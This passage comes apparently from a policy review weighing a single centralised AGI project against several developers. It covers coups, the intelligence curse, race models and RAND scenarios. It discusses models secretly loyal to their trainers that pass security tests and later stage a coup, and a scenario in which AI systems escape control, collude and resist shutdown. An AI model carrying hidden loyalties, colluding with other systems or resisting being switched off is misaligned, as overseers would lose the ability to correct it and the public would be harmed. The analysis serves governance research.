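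Some people favour a single project because they think one is coming anyway and should be designed well as early as possible. Forethought agrees that early design would help if a single project were coming anyway, but doubts that it is. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, though not necessarily just one. Forethought argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the income could support two projects. That slightly understates the income needed, because competition also lowers prices. In the demand example, a second firm would enter only once the lone firm's earnings reached 2.25 times the development cost.

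One company might still pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI. Forethought suggests that a government could counter this by making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute. A government that wants AGI for defence can also hire several contractors instead of building one project.

### What several developers are worth

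An example with invented numbers shows how much rival developers could raise the chance that abuse is exposed. Suppose someone has hidden a loyalty to one leader inside a widely used model, and each developer has a 30% chance of exposing it, including the guilty one, whose own staff may talk. With one developer, the chance of exposure is 30%. With four independent developers, the abuse stays hidden only if all four miss it or keep quiet. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance of exposure is 76%.

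The 76% figure assumes that the four developers are independent. Suppose they all rely on the same government for contracts, electricity and security clearances, and the hidden loyalty is to the head of that government. If there is a 50% chance that officials can silence everyone at once, the chance of exposure falls from 76% to 38%.

| Chance that the government can silence everyone | One developer | Four developers | Twenty developers |
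|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 6% | 15% | 20% |

Four developers always give a higher chance of exposure than one in the same row, but adding developers cannot raise that chance above the chance that the government fails to silence them. If the government has a 60% chance of silencing them, four dependent developers give about a 30% chance of exposure, no better than a single developer that nobody can silence. Soft nationalisation could therefore remove much of the benefit of having several companies, even if they all stayed in business.

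Rivals also know less than insiders. If the guilty developer's staff have a 30% chance of exposing the abuse and each of three outside companies has only a 10% chance, the combined chance of exposure is 49%.

With more developers, more people also have the opportunity for abuse. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of attempting something, independently of the others. A single project then has a 3.5% chance of an attempt that goes unexposed (5% × 70%). With four developers, even at the full 76% rate of exposure, the chance of at least one unexposed attempt is slightly higher, at about 4.7%. But having four developers would limit the damage, because a rogue company would face three capable opponents, unlike a rogue single project, which would face none. The case for several developers probably rests more on that limit than on detection.

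### Seizing power with AI

Seizing control of a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working for the new ruler, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than humans could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

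A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order to fire on a crowd, but a machine built only to obey its commander would fire. Governments, including the US government, are rapidly adopting AI in systems ranging from administration to national defence, according to RAND. This adoption is still far from replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse such an order.

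The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. A military might deploy robots in good faith after they passed every security test, and the robots might later carry out a coup for the people who trained them.

A small group might also have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or attacking computer systems. The group could use these abilities to gain power gradually, perhaps without breaking any law for a long time, until it was strong enough to take over.

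The number of projects affects these routes differently. Exclusive access is much easier to keep when no competitor has similar models and no customer is about to switch to one. Secret loyalties are probably easier to hide when few outside experts can look for them. But a president who wants obedient machines does not need a single project, since several suppliers might each agree to build them. That route depends on whether the law and the systems themselves limit whose orders the machines follow. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set such limits and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that auditors look for secret loyalties.

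Nobody has built the systems discussed here, and it is an open technical question how reliably anyone could plant a lasting secret loyalty in one. The political half of the argument is better supported, because rulers do depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

### The intelligence curse

Citizens could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) observe that a government has two selfish reasons to look after its people: they produce income it can tax, and they can remove it by voting or revolt. If AI does most of the work, the income comes from AI companies instead, and the first reason weakens.

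Suppose a government spends 100 on schooling, which raises the pupils' lifetime earnings by 300. At a tax rate of 40%, the treasury eventually gets back 120, so the schooling pays for itself, ignoring interest. If AI later does most jobs better than people can, the same schooling might raise earnings by only 50. The treasury would then get back 20 and lose 80, so the government might still fund schooling, but it would need a reason other than money.

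Democratic governments often have reasons to support citizens beyond the tax revenue they bring in. Pensions rarely pay for themselves, but elected governments keep paying them, largely because pensioners vote. So a change in tax revenue is not enough to show that governments would stop supporting their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to states' current need for people to staff the security forces and run the legal system. If AI took over that work as well, citizens would keep the vote but have less to bargain with if a government began to ignore it.

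Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from *rentier states*, which fund themselves largely with income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Many of these countries are poorer or less free than one would expect given their resources, a pattern that economists and political scientists call the *resource curse*. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

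The pattern has large exceptions. *Position* (2026), which calls for a tax on AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, asserts that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with figures that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut its child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand live births to 9, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and a similarly long-lasting autocrat, but its infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

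Dependence on resource money does not predict well how rich or well governed a country will be either. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Yet by their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Congo about a third from mining, and Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up dependent on oil.

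A country's institutions seem to matter more than the income itself. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had an honest civil service and decades of stable democracy before it found oil. On this evidence, AI income would be much less dangerous to a country that already had a healthy democracy than to an autocracy or a weak democracy.

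Oman's success is less reassuring. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to fear of revolt, arguing that autocrats who face a credible threat spend on welfare to prevent an uprising. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless, so rulers would no longer need that spending to stay safe. They add that AI, unlike oil, does not run out, so a government funded by AI would have less reason to develop other sources of income. The argument about revolt is the strongest part of their case because it explains how AI could remove a check on rulers that has worked in oil states.

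AI income also differs from oil income because a company can shift its AI profits abroad through licences, cloud contracts and the location of its intellectual property, while an oil field cannot move. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) therefore treats the share of the rents that the public captures as the central problem. It points to the public investment institutions of Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated rents into broad public assets. A government that failed to capture the rents would have too little money to help its citizens, rather than so much that it grew indifferent to them.

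Several private companies could cause the intelligence curse as easily as one state project, since either can replace workers who pay taxes. However, a state project's income would go straight to the government, without a legislature having to vote for a tax. That would make the money easier to share, but also easier for a ruler to keep. As a remedy, *The Intelligence Curse* favours safety technologies that need no central authority, AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and institutions closer to ordinary citizens.

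### The case for a single project

The alternative to a single project is a small number of large, powerful companies. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the risk of concentrated power already exists because so few companies train frontier models. Drago and Laine go further and expect successful AI companies to have economic power that only states have had.

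The public has no say in who runs these companies. Shareholders can sometimes replace the head of a company, but not a founder who holds most of the votes. By contrast, voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and a legislature can cut off its money. Ackerman's call for public ownership draws on the same distrust of private owners. Someone who fears a company's secret loyalties more than a president's ambitions has good reason to prefer a public project.

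That advantage lasts only as long as elections work, and a government with sole control of advanced AI would be unusually well placed to undermine them. Four years between presidential elections is also a long time given how fast AI is advancing. Voters can hold an elected government accountable for misusing an AI project much as they can for misusing an army, but countries do not usually rely on the next election alone to control their armies.

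Security is the more practical argument for a single project, which would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money for defending them and access to the government's best protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research that concluded that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Forethought accepts that one project would probably be harder to steal from, but argues that it might attract heavier and earlier attacks and, if it grew large enough, could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought also argues that the government could give strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

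Forethought guesses that centralising would do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has great resources and would try harder to get them. This seems right, but it does not settle whether governments can protect four companies as well as one project. Security specialists would have to answer that, and Forethought admits it lacks their expertise.

### Safeguards inside a central project

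Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single project safer if the US government has already decided to have one, but takes no position on whether it should. Her seven proposals, which draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, mostly aim to ensure that someone notices danger and can stop the work.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased their computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which US agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could contest it through a representative who kept their names secret.

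Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted by contacting one designated colleague, though longer halts would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. Restarting would be harder, because the project would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It would need one before and after the main training run, before using the model internally and before giving the model new permissions.

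A civilian board of technical experts would judge these cases, and work could continue only if a supermajority approved. Congress would give the board its powers by law. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, her proposed board could forbid a training run.

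Below the board, an internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The remaining proposals cover foreign intelligence and crisis planning, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research.

These are mainly safeguards against accidents, theft and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her scope, although she lists an internal coup among the crises to plan for and says that stopping one might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Her board would judge whether a system is technically safe, not what the government does with it. A model that obeyed the president perfectly could therefore pass all four checkpoints. To address this, the safety case would also have to establish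 whose orders the model follows and which it refuses, and auditors outside the executive would have to check the safety case.

One of her points favours centralising. Competing companies are tempted to weaken their safety thresholds when a less careful rival pulls ahead, while a single project with no domestic rival could keep one set of thresholds. But she concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so following her rules would probably mean long pauses. A government that had set up the project to beat China might not tolerate many.

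Forethought sketches a narrower design that deals with power more directly. The central project would handle only initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers could still choose among sellers, and more outside experts could examine the models. But every seller would depend on the central project, so a government that controlled it could cut them all off at once.

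### Private governance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that frontier AI needs oversight but doubts that a government monopoly should provide it. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from *tort liability*, the duty to compensate people for harm, when customers misuse its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

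Ball argues against a central regulator partly because he thinks it would end up serving special interests. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, so officials tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens would also lobby the regulator, perhaps to require that a licensed person review every AI answer in their field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

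He also doubts that a government agency could do this work well, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and Congress often underfunds them. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. Ball reported in 2025 that it was underfunded and used outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support. He expects companies to share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

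Much of this applies more strongly to a single state project, where the same government would build and judge the models. But Ball's scheme targets physical harm and property loss, such as from fraud and cyberattacks by users, and does little about a developer or government that wants power. A reckless company could decline to join. Certifiers might compete for business by being lenient, a danger Ball recognises and tries to prevent. The liability shield could leave some victims without compensation. Certifiers would also need government authorisation, which an administration that wanted a compliant developer could threaten to withdraw from any certifier that objected.

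## Models of racing, secrecy and release

Whoever controls an advanced model has to decide whether to let others use it. The monopolist in the demand example had already decided to sell and only needed to choose a price. A developer in a race also has to consider how much a release would help its rivals.

Developers release models mainly to make money, but they have other motives too. The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives examples from three Chinese firms. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud business, and DeepSeek published its own to attract researchers. Releasing a model also gives its developer data from users about where it fails, and a government may want voters to see some benefit from a programme they pay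 for.

Holding a model back has advantages as well. Competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers, and criminals can find harmful uses for it. If a model gives an army a new ability, such as breaking into enemy networks, the army will not want the enemy to study it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model earns the developer 10 but helps rivals enough to shorten the developer's lead by four months. A private firm that values each month of lead at 2 would lose 8 and gain 10, so it releases the model. A state that values each month at 5 would lose 20 and gain 10, so it holds the model back. If the state also counts a benefit of 15 to users, its gain rises to 25, which exceeds the loss of 20, and it releases the model.

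Secrecy therefore depends on which gains and losses the decision-maker counts, not on public ownership alone. A state-owned company told to maximise profit might value a month of lead at 2, as the private firm does, and release the model. A private firm hoping for a large military contract might value a month at 4 and keep the model secret. Weak security also favours release. If spies would steal the model anyway and erase three of the four months, the developer would lose only one more month by releasing it, and even the state that ignores users would gain 5 from doing so.

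### How racing affects safety

A developer that fears losing its lead can save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that temptation. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

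A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. But its AI also becomes more dangerous, which costs it ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance at

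*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, while the advantage of getting slightly ahead stays the same.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but a close second can force it to be careless. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore accepts defeat only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win.

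When μ is 2, skill can add twice as much to a team's score as dropping all precautions, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

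Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five can lower the chance of disaster, from 4.7% to 4.0% when μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

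Merging companies into national projects might improve safety less than having fewer teams suggests, because national rivals may dislike each other more than companies do. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, and everyone knew everyone's capability, the chance of disaster would fall only from 45% to 42%. If the two projects also kept their capabilities secret, it would fall to 33%. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so these percentages show only the direction of each effect.

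### When restraint is stable

The teams in that model can choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risks. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

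A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and loses *c*. If A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had at the baseline pace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If *c* is 20, neither country benefits from accelerating alone, so restraint is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same.

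Access affects the result through B. If the winner could credibly promise to share enough of the benefits to raise B from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 8, and restraint would be stable even if *c* were 10.

The model probably overstates the pressure to follow a reckless rival. In it, both countries lose the full *c* as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one wins, so a win by the careful country makes nobody safer. If they lost *c* only when an accelerating country won, a country with these payoffs would hold back even against an accelerating rival once *c* was above about 53.

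Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If they fix their pace at the start, restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < C − F.

C is what a country earns in a round when both are careful, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With *c* at 10 and a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive, C has to exceed F by about 0.67. When that chance falls to 50%, C has to exceed F by 6, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why C would exceed F at all. A country that accelerated would presumably have better products to sell, unless accidents drove its customers away. The threat of punishment can help restraint last while AGI seems distant, if both countries would accelerate permanently after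 either did so once, and if each earns more per round when both are careful than when both accelerate.

RAND's second model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a single round in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Since repetition can help in one model and hurts in the other, it would be unwise to assume that rivals will learn restraint just from dealing with each other over time.

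They would also need to know whether the other side was cheating. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 model by Sytsma and Alvin Moon, governments decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to get AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to notice. The prospect of being caught deters less once AGI seems near, because the rival has little time left to punish cheating. A government could monitor a central programme more easily, but it would still have to show a rival enough of the programme to prove compliance.

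### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the premises behind a national crash programme but argue that they are reasons not to start one. The first premise is that *superintelligence*, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.

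A rival that accepted the same premises would see the programme as a threat to its existence. The rival could steal the research, which would remove the lead, or attack before the programme finished. Better security makes theft harder but gives the rival more reason to attack. The programme could avoid both only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the work had got, or expected to win. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so nobody would need to beat it. Hiding the work would be difficult because a programme of that size would show in its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. If the rival expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to slow down.

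Building the system first would not end the danger. AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Only very rapid progress could give one state that much of a lead, and progress that fast would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the AI stayed under control, the people controlling it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies.

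Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would contradict their description of the game.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even unreliable inspections could be enough to persuade it.

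But the illustration makes holding back alone only slightly worse than racing together, although the second premise implies that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes for a state. If holding back alone scored −50 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 86% confident that its rival would hold back too. If mutual racing were also almost as disastrous, at −45, the figure would fall to about 38%. Agreement therefore depends largely on whether leaders fear a shared catastrophe as much as they fear losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

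Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could enforce such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres and leave ordinary AI alone. They rely partly on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful about AI. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. A narrow treaty might still work, because counting the largest training runs should be easier than checking what every army does with AI. But companies use some of the largest data centres to make ordinary products, and inspectors could miss a project if developers learned to train on scattered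 sites or with much less compute.

### A lead large enough to slow down

Supporters of a crash programme often argue that a large lead would make development safer. A country a year ahead could spend six months on extra testing and still finish first, while a country two months ahead could not. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams that know each other's capabilities supports this. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader only 20% safety, and a lead of 0.8 allows 80%.

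The leader would have to keep its lead, know how large it was and be willing to use it up. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year. If that estimate is right, a six-month pause would leave the United States behind. Releases would also shorten the lead. In the earlier example, where each release shortened the lead by four months, a country with a twelve-month lead that needed six months for safety would have enough time left after one release but not after two.

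Katzke and Futerman object that if a lead were large enough to let the leader slow down, the rival would know it could not catch up and would then have the most reason to attack. This is a serious problem if the winner would dominate everyone else. If winning would bring less power than that, an attack is less likely, but the case for a crash programme is also weaker.

### Deterrence by sabotage

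Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope that the threat of sabotage will deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. If a state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack that spoiled a training run or, in the extreme, a strike on its data centres. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give rivals some view into them.

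Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if the project succeeds, and sabotage would cut the chance of success from 40% to 10%. Sabotage is then worth 30 to the rival, which will attack if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation and other consequences. If the developer spread the work over hidden sites, so that sabotage cut the chance only to 30%, an attack would be worth 10. A state that wants to win therefore has good reason to hide and scatter its project, which would weaken the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

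Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger, because a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas nobody knows which training run would give its owner dominance. In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertain period before AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes developers cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. He adds that a state that can attack anonymously has less retaliation to fear. Deniability might therefore make the threat of sabotage more believable, but it would also make attacks on harmless projects more likely.

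James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The attacker would have to find every weapon despite decoys and concealment, and could never fully test its plan. If he is right, a nuclear state has much less to fear from a rival's AGI, and bombing another nuclear state's data centre would be extremely unwise. His argument undermines the case for both a crash programme and deterrence by sabotage.

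Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. There is little evidence that leaders would carry out the threat of preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China went on to build its bomb. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes early plays of a game designed to test when rivals would attack each other's AI programmes, so researchers are still investigating the assumptions behind this kind of deterrence.

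These positions would lead to quite different rules for secrecy and civilian use.

| Position | Secrecy | What civilians could use |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large lead | Strict for weights and research | Older or weaker models, and newer ones only if the lead is long enough |
| Agree not to build superintelligence (Katzke and Futerman) | Limited, because rivals must be able to check large training runs | AI below the agreed limit |
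| Deter rivals by threatening sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Strict for the weights of the most capable models, but rivals can see into data centres | Most AI, with checks to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists |

If deterrence or a treaty worked, a month's lead would be worth less, because nobody could use it to dominate. In the earlier example, a state that valued a month at 2 instead of 5 would release the model even if it ignored the benefit to users. But deterrence also exposes civilians to sabotage, since they may depend on the data centres a rival would attack.

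### One winner and unified states

All these arguments depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. In the first RAND model, if B were 80 instead of 20, accelerating alone would gain only 4, and restraint would be stable even at the lower cost of 10. Nobody has measured how much more the winner would actually get. The Cipher Brief argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a permanent lead, which fits how quickly rivals have caught up so far. But they have caught up mostly while people were improving the models, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that leads could last much longer if AI improved itself.

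Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new AI weapons, whatever course the technology takes. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the proposal, Mueller warns that governments that see a winner-takes-all race may neglect the danger of conflict along the way.

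The other untested assumption is that each state acts as one agent. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments choose the pace and companies follow, but Chinese AI firms compete fiercely with one another and have different reasons for releasing models. A government that signed an agreement would have to make all of its companies comply. If each of five companies had a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, all five would comply only 59% of the time. A single national project would reduce that problem, which is an advantage for arms control.

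It would not give the country's leaders the same interests as its citizens. In the earlier case where *c* is 20, restraint is stable because accelerating alone gains only 16. If a ruler expected AGI to strengthen his own hold on power and so valued winning at 150 instead of 100, accelerating alone would gain him 26. He would race, although his country would be better off if both sides held back.

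## Scenario studies and policy exercises

A scenario is a story about a possible future that starts from stated assumptions. It can include details that a formal model of an AI race leaves out, such as a spy inside a laboratory, an ally who discovers a secret, or a company that sells only its second-best AI system. A good scenario shows how one event could lead to another, but not how likely those events are.

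Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the steps before it have happened. The whole scenario then has about an 11% chance of coming true. A less detailed version with only the first three steps would have about a 51% chance.

For their RAND study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose futures that would matter enormously, even if they were unlikely. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's 1962 observation that planners tend to treat whatever is unfamiliar as improbable and so never examine it. Their choice is reasonable, but the study gives no probabilities, and a planner needs at least a rough one to decide what to do about each future. For example, a $50 precaution that would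 prevent a $10,000 loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios and discussed them with 26 people, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. They then wrote eight final scenarios, assuming that AGI is possible and would transform the world. The scenarios differ in how many actors are developing AGI and in what happens to American power.

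| Outcome | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

"The New '90s" is the scenario closest to state-led development. American companies build AGI in partnership with the US government, which takes direct control because the technology helps attackers more than defenders. American firms of every size can build on the new data centres. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in applying it. The American economy booms, and the US government decides which other countries get access and how to distribute the benefits.

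The scenario does not specify whether the profits go to shareholders, taxpayers or workers. It also assumes that policymakers find ways to manage the social disruption and that the government keeps its legitimacy. These assumptions rule out most of the harms that Forethought fears a single project could cause.

In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and the European Union let their own firms and universities use it widely but keep chips and models from their rivals. The allies grow richer and the rivals fall behind. This strategy works only if the allies keep cooperating, because the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain.

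The United States comes out ahead in both scenarios, but comparing them does not show what direct government control would change, because Pavel and colleagues also changed the technology. In the coalition scenario, attack and defence stay in balance, so spreading AGI widely is fairly safe and even helps society defend itself, whereas in "The New '90s" wide use would be dangerous. This difference in assumptions could alone explain the difference in access. To isolate the effect of state control, a study would have to keep the technology the same and change only who directs it.

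"Cold War 2" is the scenario closest to nationalist development. It counts as a race among several developers, although only large firms and states can afford to take part. The United States and China try to deny each other the means to build AGI, fail, and end up with roughly equal systems. Each then tries to make other countries dependent on its own system. In the earlier price examples, a second supplier helped foreign buyers only if it competed for the same customers. Countries already dependent on one system would miss much of that benefit, though a country that had not yet chosen could probably bargain with both sides.

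In "Authoritarian Advantage", the Chinese government receives most of the gains. Robots replace low-skilled workers, surveillance finds dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and China wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute. The United States suffers high unemployment and unrest, and its attempt to do without Chinese manufacturing slows growth. Dictators' subordinates often hide bad news from them, but Pavel and colleagues suppose that an AI adviser would be both loyal and truthful. Even a truthful adviser would give bad advice if local officials fed it false figures.

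The other four futures are less about who receives the income. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI turns out to be cheap, and governments lose power to companies, criminals and anyone else who can run it. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control, cooperate with one another and become too important to switch off. This scenario appears in the column for a single leading developer, but it describes several companies and states racing each other. In "The Corked Bottle", the United States and China both quietly break a treaty. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan.

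The grid measures success by how much power the United States has relative to its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues considered another outcome, in which both superpowers gain at the expense of everyone else, but included it in the first two rows because one side would usually gain more. A separate row for that outcome would have been the most important one for a country that owns neither models nor chips.

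The study concludes that the degree of centralisation may be the most important factor in how AGI changes world politics. Interviewees often mentioned it, and many thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, although some also feared the concentration of power. But centralisation is one of the two axes of the grid, so every scenario depends on it by design. The interviewees also commented on an earlier set of futures, not the final eight.

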